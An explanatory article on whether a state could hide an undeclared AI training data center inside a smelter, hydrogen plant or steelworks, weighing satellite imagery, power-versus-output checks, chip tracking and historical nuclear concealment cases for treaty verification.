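# Aluminum smelters, hydrogen plants and steelworks as cover for large AI data centers

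## What the disguise would be and why it is considered

Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system, because computing is something a state can count. The most capable systems are trained on thousands of specialized chips, few companies make those chips, and a large cluster draws as much electricity as a city. A state that meant to break such an agreement would need an undeclared data center, one it was required to report but did not, and an innocent explanation for the electricity. Aluminum smelters and some hydrogen plants and steelworks use power on the same scale, so heavy industry is considered as possible cover.

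### Limits on chips, and the problem of finding them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, has drafted a detailed agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make the ban verifiable, it would allow no cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip; sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four with thresholds, the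 strict ones ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Big clusters worry the drafters most because they are fast. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 H100-equivalents need about 117 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 need a little over a day, and 100,000 need less than three hours. Even if the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would reach it in about four months.

In a declared data center, inspectors can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, rerun a sample of the declared work and, if doubts remain, have the power cut. They can do this only if they know where the data center is. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat the search for hidden capacity as a separate task, and they expect it to fail before the others as smaller clusters become dangerous. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, similarly distinguish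 unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training in known ones.

Tracking the chips could make the search unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because they think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips and link them into one training run. But chips sold before tracking starts would have to be traced afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a rough but high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

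States can search for data center buildings partly through national technical means, the arms-control term for satellites and other monitoring that need no permission from the other side. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably show data centers above roughly 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, as long as nobody is hiding them. They do not rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they call the larger size difficult to conceal.

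Monitors can also look for the heavy transmission lines that large data centers need, which Scher and colleagues note are visible even in public satellite imagery. They name aluminum smelters and desalination plants as facilities with comparable needs, so a transmission line shows that a site uses a lot of power but not what the power is for. They propose sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters to make sure none has been secretly refitted as a data center. Wasil and colleagues also list disguise as another high-energy facility, such as a power plant, among the weaknesses of remote monitoring. Industrial cover is one of several hiding places under study; *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed.

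### From megawatts to chips

The amount of compute a smelter's power supply could run depends on the power used by both the chips and the equipment around them. An H100 uses 700 watts by itself, so 100,000 of them use 70 MW. Their servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, which comes to about 120 MW for 100,000.

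Newer chips use less power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, which also estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, listed Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest in late November 2026, with 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 kW in the older estimate. Three more of the five largest sites (Stargate Abilene, Meta Prometheus and Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta) use between 0.8 and 0.9 kW. The fifth, New Carlisle in Indiana, where Amazon runs its own chips, uses nearly 1.3 kW.

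These figures cover only IT power, the power for the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, so 1.1 kW at the grid connection is a reasonable round estimate for one H100-equivalent of recent hardware. A site with a 500 MW supply could hold about 450,000 of them, enough to pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in about forty minutes.

The number is uncertain, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of IT power about an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The make of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Huawei's site at Horinger, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, at 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each. A state limited to these chips would get at most half the compute from each megawatt.

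What counts as a "large" data center also changes over time. At the start of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 held that record in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A data center with that much compute would now need only about 110 MW. Many ordinary factories have power connections that big, so a monitor who thinks only of smelters and gigawatts will miss it.

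### What the three industries do with electricity

An aluminum smelter makes aluminum from alumina (aluminum oxide). Rectifiers convert alternating current from the grid into direct current, which passes through a potline, a long row of electrolytic cells wired in series, and separates the metal from the oxygen. The process uses roughly 14 megawatt-hours (MWh) per tonne of metal and runs day and night, because the contents of the cells freeze if the power stays off for long. A smelter's electrical load is therefore large and nearly flat, like that of a busy data center.

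A water electrolysis plant also runs on direct current. Its electrolyzers split water into hydrogen and oxygen, using 50 to 55 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen. Operators can turn many of them up and down with the supply of wind or solar power. Most plants in operation are far smaller than the example in the table below, so a very large one would be novel enough to attract attention.

Steelworks vary widely in how much electricity they use. Those with blast furnaces get most of their energy from coal. An electric arc furnace uses about 0.45 MWh per tonne to melt scrap or reduced iron. It works in batches, so its load jumps when the arc strikes and drops when the crew empties the furnace. If the plant also has electrolyzers to make hydrogen for removing oxygen from iron ore, demand rises to about 3.5 MWh per tonne.

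| Site | Example | Power | H100-equivalents on the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 500,000 tonnes of metal a year | about 800 MW | about 730,000 |
| Water electrolysis plant | 50,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year | about 300 MW | about 270,000 |
| Steelworks, arc furnace only | 1.5 million tonnes of steel a year | about 80 MW | about 70,000 |
| Steelworks with its own hydrogen | 2 million tonnes of steel a year | about 800 MW | about 730,000 |
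| Colossus 2 | largest AI data center, November 2026 | 1,500–1,900 MW with cooling | 1,475,000 (estimate for the site) |

The industrial rows are yearly averages calculated from the round figures above, and an arc furnace draws well over its average while it melts. The last row gives capacity, and data centers on Epoch AI's list typically use 60 to 80 percent of theirs. Smelters are therefore the best match in size. A steelworks with arc furnaces could hide a data center of the 2024 class but not one much larger, unless it also had real or pretended hydrogen production on the site.

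### Imitation, replacement and sharing

"Disguised as a smelter" can describe quite different situations, and a check that settles one of them may be useless in another.

In an imitation, a state announces a new smelter but never builds one. It puts up long halls and a substation, then fills the halls with servers. Monitors must determine whether a smelter was ever built, and much of the evidence comes from the construction period, including what equipment arrived, who supplied it, and whether the buildings suit the declared process. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes using the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of comparing a facility with its declared design to rule out hidden rooms in AI data centers. Inspectors making the same comparison at a supposed smelter would look for the potlines.

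In replacement, the owner of a real plant secretly turns it into a data center. For example, the owner of a smelter that has run for thirty years might shut down the cells, install servers in the halls and go on reporting metal production. Old photographs of the site would be genuine, and the transmission line would have been built for the smelter. Design and construction records therefore prove little, and the monitor has to establish from deliveries, shipments, emissions or a visit that production is continuing. Scher and colleagues mean this case when they speak of refurbished smelters. Replacement differs from conversion, in which an owner closes a plant and openly reuses the site for a data center. A converted site may still interest an inspector, but its owner isn't disguising its use.

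Sharing is less obviously a disguise, because the industrial plant really works. A steelworks melts scrap and sells steel as declared, while a separate hall on its grounds holds undeclared compute on the same power connection. Because evidence of steel production does not rule out a data center, the monitor needs to compare the site's electricity use with the amount required to make that much steel. A visit can still settle the matter if the inspectors may enter every building, including those unrelated to steel. If the state has not declared the suspect site as a data center, this requires a challenge inspection, which another party to the agreement can request.

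### Checking power against product

Specific energy consumption, a standard industrial measure, is the electricity a plant uses per tonne of product. If a smelter reports producing 500,000 tonnes a year at 14 MWh a tonne, it should draw about 800 MW on average. If its power lines carry an average of 1,000 MW, some other load is using about 200 MW.

The check relies on accurate reported tonnage, so the monitor also needs a mass balance, which compares the raw materials that went in with the product and waste that came out, and all of them with the power used. Each tonne of aluminum takes a little under two tonnes of alumina. A smelter that received 600,000 tonnes of alumina in a year, and had no large stock to draw down, could have made only a little over 300,000 tonnes of metal, even if it reported 500,000. The monitor has less to weigh at a hydrogen plant, because the raw material is water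 and the plant can release the oxygen into the air.

### Where the two sides part

Those who take industrial cover seriously and those who think it would fail quickly agree that a data center's electricity use can match a plant's, but they disagree first about physical traces. A working plant receives ore or scrap by ship, rail or truck, emits particular gases and sends out metal. A data center does none of this, and it has cooling equipment that a smelter does not need. Sceptics expect monitors to notice what is missing. Others argue that a monitor with thousands of industrial sites to watch, and no right to enter most of them, may never look closely enough. Who is right largely determines whether imitation or replacement would work, but matters little for sharing, where a real plant produces the traces.

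Another dispute is whether national output figures would expose a fake smelter. A smelter that makes nothing would leave a gap of some hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year between the metal a country claims to make and the metal that anyone buys. In a country with two or three smelters, that would be a very large share of the claimed output. China makes more than 40 million tonnes a year, so a gap of 500,000 tonnes would be about one percent of its output, which may well be smaller than the errors in the statistics.

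Whether a working plant could hide a data center depends on how precisely a monitor can know how much electricity the plant should use. Smelters differ in age and design, so their consumption per tonne varies. At a smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year, a difference of one megawatt-hour per tonne comes to 57 MW. That would power recent chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, which could reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours.

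## The argument that heavy industry could hide AI compute

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, said he didn't think anyone abroad would notice if China started building the world's largest AI data center. He argued that China was building so many factories, and already did so much of the world's energy-intensive refining, that a gigawatt was "a drop in the bucket" there. Even 10 GW did not seem absurd to him.

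His example was the world's largest aluminum plant, which he believed was in China and drew more than 5 GW. He wasn't sure outsiders could tell if its operators replaced aluminum production with AI, since China could easily build ten other plants to make up the output. At 1.1 kW each, 5 GW would run about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the estimate for Colossus 2.

### Making up the lost metal

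The argument is hard to dismiss because the ten other plants would make up the output lost when a smelter is secretly replaced. The country would really produce as much aluminum as it claims, and only one plant's figure would be false. But the state would need the power twice, once for the chips and once for the new smelters. It would also have to build those smelters where satellites can see them and spread their output across other plants' accounts. For a 5 GW smelter using 14 MWh a tonne, that output would be about three million tonnes a year.

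A state might accept the loss of some aluminum production, because electricity is a small part of what a large cluster costs. Patel estimated that about 80 percent of the lifetime cost goes on the servers, 10 percent on the building and 10 percent on electricity. A government that has already paid for the chips therefore has little reason to limit their power supply to protect aluminum output. Patel also thought China could build a gigawatt data center in six months, because it constantly builds substations and power plants. As evidence that the grid could carry such loads, he cited an estimate that Bitcoin miners around the Three Gorges Dam had once used about 10 GW. But outsiders knew enough about the miners to make that estimate, which suggests that such loads can be noticed.

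Patel's claim is an informed guess about how much industrial activity observers abroad would have to check if they had no treaty and no right to visit. He did not examine a particular plant or consider what an on-site inspector would find, and he hedged both the size of the smelter and his conclusion.

### What satellite images leave open

In their catalog of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart rate satellite imagery as a highly feasible way to detect data center construction, ready in less than a year. But they say it probably cannot distinguish AI data centers from other data centers and "may struggle to differentiate data centers from other industrial buildings". They suggest that cooling equipment may be the key difference.

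The remark is a one-line note in a table, and they cite no trial in which analysts tried to tell the two kinds of building apart. They discuss cooling again elsewhere, and expect that a state could fairly easily hide the difference between the cooling of AI chips and that of ordinary servers. That comparison is narrower than the one between a data center and a smelter, so their doubt about it doesn't automatically extend to smelters. They also list infrared imaging, because a data center that runs constantly may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day. This would help distinguish it from factories that close in the evening, but much less from a smelter, which also runs constantly.

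Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Patel about detecting large sites, and call a data center with 100,000 H100s "likely detectable". They still worry about the linked clusters of 5,000 chips, which they think a government could afford even if splitting up the training made it 30 percent more expensive. Many ordinary factories use as much power as one of these clusters. Their argument therefore supports the claim that industry in general could hide compute, but it gives little support to the idea of hiding a gigawatt data center inside a smelter.

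### Why land looks easier than the seabed

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser conclude that a state is less likely to hide compute on the seabed than underground or in land-based buildings disguised as industrial plants.

They give detailed arguments for the underwater half of this ranking. Power and cooling are manageable, and satellites would rarely detect the waste heat, but repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour. Many common faults require a technician to reseat a connector or clean a fiber, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule 35 meters down. Construction would also be hard to hide, because only 14 to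 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, the nearest equivalent to the pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable.

Teague and colleagues discuss industrial buildings in a few sentences of their conclusion. They write that equipment could reach an ordinary industrial building in ordinary shipments, that staff coming and going would attract no attention, and that construction would reveal very little compared with a marine operation. They give no source or calculation for these claims. They also concede that, once finished, such a building may be easier to detect than an underwater site, but judge that the difficulty of hiding underwater construction probably outweighs this.

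The paper shows that the seabed is a bad place to train a large model, which makes almost any building on land look good by comparison, but it does not show that a disguised building would escape notice. It considers "ordinary industrial buildings" and does not discuss how a state would explain the 150 to 200 MW that it estimates for a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. A smelter would explain the power, but it is far from an ordinary building, and a state that built an imitation of one would give up much of the inconspicuous construction that the paper's ranking depends on.

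### What the argument takes for granted

The case for industrial cover depends on four claims: many plants draw as much power as a large data center, their grid connections already exist, guards and heavy traffic look normal at such sites, and the state controls the statistics that could expose the plant.

The similarity in power use is well documented. Smelters and the largest steelworks use at least as much power as every estimate for 100,000 H100s. Even Koopmanschap and Barten, who doubt that the disguise would last, find that power use alone does not identify a site. The evidence is weaker for sites of several gigawatts, because Patel was quoting the size of one plant from memory.

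There is also good evidence that developers can take over an existing power supply, because some do it openly. Patel described a cryptocurrency mine in Texas, with a 300 MW gas plant on site, whose owner was converting it to hold 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for OpenAI. xAI put its own cluster of 100,000 chips into a factory in Memphis. Using an existing connection saves time, but both sites still needed changes. The mine needed water cooling, and its equipment was so inefficient that only 180 to 200 of the 300 MW would reach the computers. At Memphis, xAI added batteries and a row of truck-mounted gas generators. An existing connection may save less time in China, if Patel is right that the country can build substations whenever it wants them. There, an old smelter's power line would be useful mainly because nobody would question its purpose.

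The assumption that guards and traffic would attract no attention is plausible if the data center shares the site with a working plant, where trucks keep bringing scrap and hundreds of people still work at the furnaces. It is much weaker if the data center replaces the plant, because the site loses the deliveries and shipments that were supposed to make it unremarkable.

The evidence that a government could control the relevant statistics is partial at best. A government can clearly withhold the kind of records that reveal data centers elsewhere. SemiAnalysis used Microsoft's contracts with fiber companies and permits to dig between sites to work out that the company was linking data centers in five regions, and a secretive state would publish neither. Inventing a consistent set of records is harder, because the plant's figures would have to agree with those of its suppliers and customers,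 some of them abroad. None of these writers shows that a state could manage this for years. Patel's version of the argument requires the least control over statistics, since it leaves the national total true.

The state could hide AI compute this way only if it had chips that nobody was tracking. Patel's host therefore concluded that outsiders who wanted to limit Chinese AI would have to do it through chips. Patel agreed that neither power nor buildings limited China. He estimated that the newest Nvidia chips at the time used about 2 kW each, including supporting equipment. At that rate, even a million untracked chips, roughly the number Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, would use about 2 GW, less than half the power available at a 5 GW smelter.

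### Iraq's enrichment plants

States have hidden electricity-intensive plants before. In the 1980s Iraq set out to enrich uranium at two sites by electromagnetic isotope separation, a method from the Second World War. Charged uranium atoms are accelerated through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so lighter and heavier atoms land in separate collectors. The magnets and beams use a great deal of electricity for very little product. Inspectors established the scale of the program only after the Gulf War of 1991.

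*Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian 2015) lists the two sites among many attempts to hide nuclear facilities. One was in an isolated valley on the Tigris and the other, Tarmiya, was in a huge grove of date palms. Both locations shielded the sites from people on the ground. The builders at Tarmiya also tried to keep the high-voltage connection from revealing the plant to observers overhead. Iran later took similar care with the electrical supply of its enrichment plant at Natanz. Both governments evidently expected foreign analysts to look for signs of a power supply.

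A state using heavy industry as cover could avoid that problem. Iraq had to hide its electricity supply from analysts, but the operator of a supposed smelter could leave large power lines in view because smelters are expected to have them. To that extent, the precedent strengthens the argument. It also shows that a government may spend heavily on secrecy when it wants the result badly enough.

The Iraqi case is less useful for judging whether the disguise would work. Pabian doesn't say how much power the plants drew or what analysts made of them before the war, so we can't conclude that a load of hundreds of megawatts went unrecognized. A declared smelter is also expected to produce metal, whereas a hidden plant isn't expected to produce anything. And enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can look for long afterwards, while a training run leaves no such residue in the building.

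The Soviet record suggests that large plants are harder to hide. The Soviet Union built three plutonium reactors inside a mountain, yet by 1965 the United States had correctly identified all of its centers for producing fissile material, according to an American intelligence history that Pabian quotes. Analysts did this with overhead images far coarser than today's. However, those sites had distinctive features that analysts had learned to recognize, and the same history describes significant gaps in what the United States knew about other parts of the program. Analysts also had sixteen years after the first Soviet bomb test to finish identifying the sites, whereas a large hidden cluster could pass the draft agreement's ceiling within hours. A monitor who takes even a year to recognize a data center disguised as a smelter may be too late to prevent the training it was built for.

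### A false alarm in China

In early 2013 a man who described himself as a former CIA analyst found a large group of new buildings in China on Google Earth and called it a "Mystery Complex". A blog at *Wired* magazine covered the story, and other outlets speculated about a sinister purpose. The speculation died down when a reporter phoned Stefan Geens, a blogger who wrote about satellite mapping and knew the area. Geens recognized the complex as an ordinary industrial park.

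Pabian uses the episode to show how easily people misread such images, and he gives other examples. Commentators suspected that a building in northeastern Syria held uranium centrifuges until a German journalist interviewed the engineer who had built it as a cotton-spinning plant. The round concrete foundation of a thirty-story hotel near Shiraz in Iran looked much like the early stages of the reactor at Arak.

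These errors support part of the argument that heavy industry could hide AI compute, because someone with a clear picture of a large industrial site may still not know what happens inside it. Local information corrected each mistake: Geens had been to the area, the journalist found the engineer, and street-level photographs identified the hotel. Foreign monitors would have less local information in a country that restricts travel and controls what its people publish.

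These mistakes don't support the argument, however, because people took harmless buildings for secret facilities, while a successful disguise requires trained analysts to take a secret facility for a harmless one. The "Mystery Complex" is especially weak evidence, since one man raised the alarm, apparently without the peer review that Pabian recommends. False alarms still matter to a monitor, because if a few thousand factories could each pass for a data center in a satellite image, most suspicions will be wrong, and every challenge inspection that finds only a factory makes the next one harder to justify.

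Time often clears up such confusion. The hotel's foundation was ambiguous in 2009, but by 2014 the tower was clearly not a reactor. Archived images can also help. After a secret Syrian reactor came to light, analysts used old public images to date the start of its construction to about July 2001, even though the images were too coarse to show a single building clearly. Analysts could likewise compare years of images from before and during the construction of an imitation smelter with those of real smelters. If a data center replaced a real smelter, however, those images would show a genuine smelter being built, and the halls might look much the same from above after the cells were shut down.

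## The argument that such a disguise would be found out

People who doubt that such a disguise would last usually start with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, and at several hundred megawatts the equipment that removes that heat is normally too big to fit indoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database of large sites, names massive chillers as a key reason outsiders can find such sites. A smelter loses most of its heat to air that rises through the roof, so rows of chillers beside one would look out of place.

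### Estimating power from fans and towers

Epoch AI's analysts distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A smelter also has a substation, and generators have become a less reliable sign because the largest new AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity than they would need to run at full power. An analyst examining a declared smelter would therefore have to rely mostly on the cooling units.

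To turn cooling equipment into megawatts, the analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. They identify the type of equipment, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

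Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling must also remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power use to that of its computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower, and a calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gave almost the same number. A 500 MW data center would need 12 to 17 towers of that size.

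Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors were smaller in its checks. In two cases it obtained the actual capacity and found its estimates nearly perfect, and elsewhere they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on its reference data, which accounts for some of the agreement.

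Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center is harder to assess because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

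A factor-of-two error matters little if the analyst only wants to know whether a supposed smelter contains computers, because cooling equipment for 250 MW of servers would be as hard to explain as equipment for 500 MW. The error matters much more at a site with both a working plant and a data center. Many working plants have cooling towers, and the analyst would need to know how many the plant requires.

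### Finding a site and checking a known one

In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million delivered by then. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

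These percentages don't measure how likely a hidden data center is to be found. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so much of the remaining compute is at sites that nobody has tried to hide. Its analysts also didn't find the 46 percent by scanning the whole planet, but usually started from news, company announcements, other databases and social media posts. For example, *The New York Times* alerted them to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Because they knew the county, they could look for a large area of cleared land in satellite images, and they recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find data centers by accident, as when a search for one of Meta's buildings turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. A state with an undeclared data center would give them far fewer leads.

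The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, describes satellite photographs as poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, since the buildings may be too generic. The analyst would need other evidence to know where to look.

Photographs are much better for checking public claims about a known site than for finding a hidden one. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows that the foundations were unfinished. In Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data center, and photographs from a small plane showed 35.

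A state that uses a smelter as cover has to declare it, and smelters are few compared with factories in general, so a monitor could list them and buy high-resolution images of every one. This strengthens the skeptics' case more than the author's doubts about searching weaken it. The advantage is smaller if the data center shares a large power connection with a working plant, because there are many more such plants to check.

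Colossus is a rough example of what happens when a data center moves into an industrial building. xAI used an existing factory, and the author concedes that the main hall might not be recognizable by itself. The cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, three substations and rows of turbines around it are recognizable, and xAI still needed outdoor cooling despite moving into a factory. But the company wasn't hiding anything, and the analyst already knew the address. Estimates of the site's power also ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

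While a data center is under construction, its open foundations can reveal how the owner plans to arrange the rows of servers. Once the roof is on, satellite images show little change. Thermal images may help identify finished buildings. The imagery company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signs of a data center to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

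### What Clymer's classifier can and cannot tell a monitor

A monitor with thousands of sites to check would want software to screen the images first. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

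The break at 10 MW makes sense because the type of cooling a data center uses depends on its size. Large cooling towers are only economical above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits on about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have such towers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 kW it fits into a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

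The 10 MW site is conspicuous because it has a lot of cooling for a small building. That clue is much less useful at a smelter, where the halls are hundreds of meters long. An analyst would have to know what cooling a smelter needs, and a computer program would have to learn it from examples.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were in the sample, how often the program raised a false alarm, or whether smelters and steelworks were among the buildings it had to reject. Without the false alarm rate, a perfect score above 10 MW is weak evidence that the program would work in a search, since a program that called every building a data center would get the same score. Suppose a country had 5,000 large industrial sites and one of them concealed a data center. If the program wrongly flagged 2 percent of the others, the monitor would have to investigate about 100 ordinary sites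 along with the one concealing the data center.

The result is good evidence that a program can recognize a large data center that looks like one. But it also comes from undisguised data centers, so it doesn't show whether a program could recognize one built to look like a smelter. The Federation of American Scientists calls the practical use of automated detection "primarily conceptual at present" and treats the difficulty of separating data centers from other industrial facilities as a problem for future research.

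### When the electricity bill fits the disguise

Electricity records could expose a data center that passes for something else in photographs but draws far too much power, and photographs could show telltale cooling at a site whose power draw is unremarkable. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using both for this reason.

Steady power use alone would not identify a disguised data center, because the loads listed as equally steady include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses, and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. Monitors would also need the cooperation of the electricity companies, whose records might not include a site with its own generators.

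Industrial cover weakens the combined check in a way that other disguises don't, because it explains the site's electricity use. The electricity bill would expose 500 MW of servers hidden in a supposed warehouse, but the same bill would be plausible for a smelter. For example, if two independent methods, one of them based on power use, each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a site, together they would have a 75 percent chance. Industrial cover would reduce that to 50 percent, unless someone could also check the power use against the plant's output.

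Other sensors add little to a search. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a training run's heavy data traffic stays inside the building, and that the operator can disguise the modest amount that goes out. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they can only confirm an existing suspicion.

Their doubts concern concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, while a 500 MW smelter connection could power about 450,000. Most disguises must be harder to maintain at this size, since a bigger site needs more equipment, chips and people. A smelter is a partial exception because a 500 MW power supply looks more natural for one than a 50 MW supply, although the cooling becomes harder to explain.

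The range is a weak basis for confidence on either side. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge as a limitation that active concealment is "under-investigated" and carries large uncertainty. Their estimate that monitors can find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better than published research. They considered only technical feasibility, so the range leaves out the chance that a government refuses access or that a monitor's own government hesitates to make an accusation.

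### Chip records and insiders

A disguised data center still needs chips and people to install and repair them. Many writers on verification therefore do not expect satellites alone to reveal one. In an early version of this view, Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 combining satellites and power monitoring with financial intelligence, a register of chip locations, inspections of chip factories, detection of illegal chip sales, and protection for whistleblowers. The six-layer verification scheme that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 would also use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services to find hidden capacity, and would track chips from production. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included a register of chip locations and five included whistleblower protection.

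Chip records are promising because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. If inspectors can follow each chip from these companies to a declared data center, a state cannot get chips for a data center disguised as a smelter, however convincing the disguise.

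Records of chips sold earlier may show that some are missing but not where they are. The number missing can still narrow the search. If a company had bought 450,000 H100-equivalents and could not account for them, monitors would know that a single site holding them all would need about 500 MW, and they could start with places that have a power connection that large. This would work less well if the state had spread the chips over many small sites, but it would then not need a smelter to hide them.

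Insiders could also reveal the data center, whatever the building looks like. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, which implies that a site of several hundred megawatts would leave many. When a data center replaces a smelter, there are unusually many possible witnesses. The crews who once ran the smelting cells know that the cells are cold, and the truck drivers and dockworkers know that alumina no longer arrives. Some of the chip technicians would know what kind of building they work in.

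Nobody has estimated the chance that one of these people would talk. That chance depends on whether they can reach someone abroad and on what would happen to them and their families if they did. A state with firm control over its population could keep the chance low for some time, but it would need to do so for everyone involved for as long as the site operated.

### Chips outside the records

The reply to the argument from chip records is that companies sold millions of chips before anyone began to track them for an agreement. Epoch AI has not connected 4.5 million chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. They expect about a million to stay untraced, and even that would be more than enough for one disguised smelter. If the average chip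 among them matched an H100, fewer than half would fill a 500 MW site.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about tracing. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) recommends that the United States and China set up a joint system to monitor each other's AI development. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, summarizes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would find existing chips. Most are in data centers too large and power-hungry to hide easily, and the governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The forecasters estimate that these methods would account for 98.5 percent of all chips.

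The two estimates differ partly because Epoch AI works mainly from public sources, whereas the scenario gives two powerful governments the right to see the companies' books. Of today's 20.2 million chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 1.5 percent of that would be three million. An equally effective tracing effort could therefore miss ten times as much if it started a few years later.

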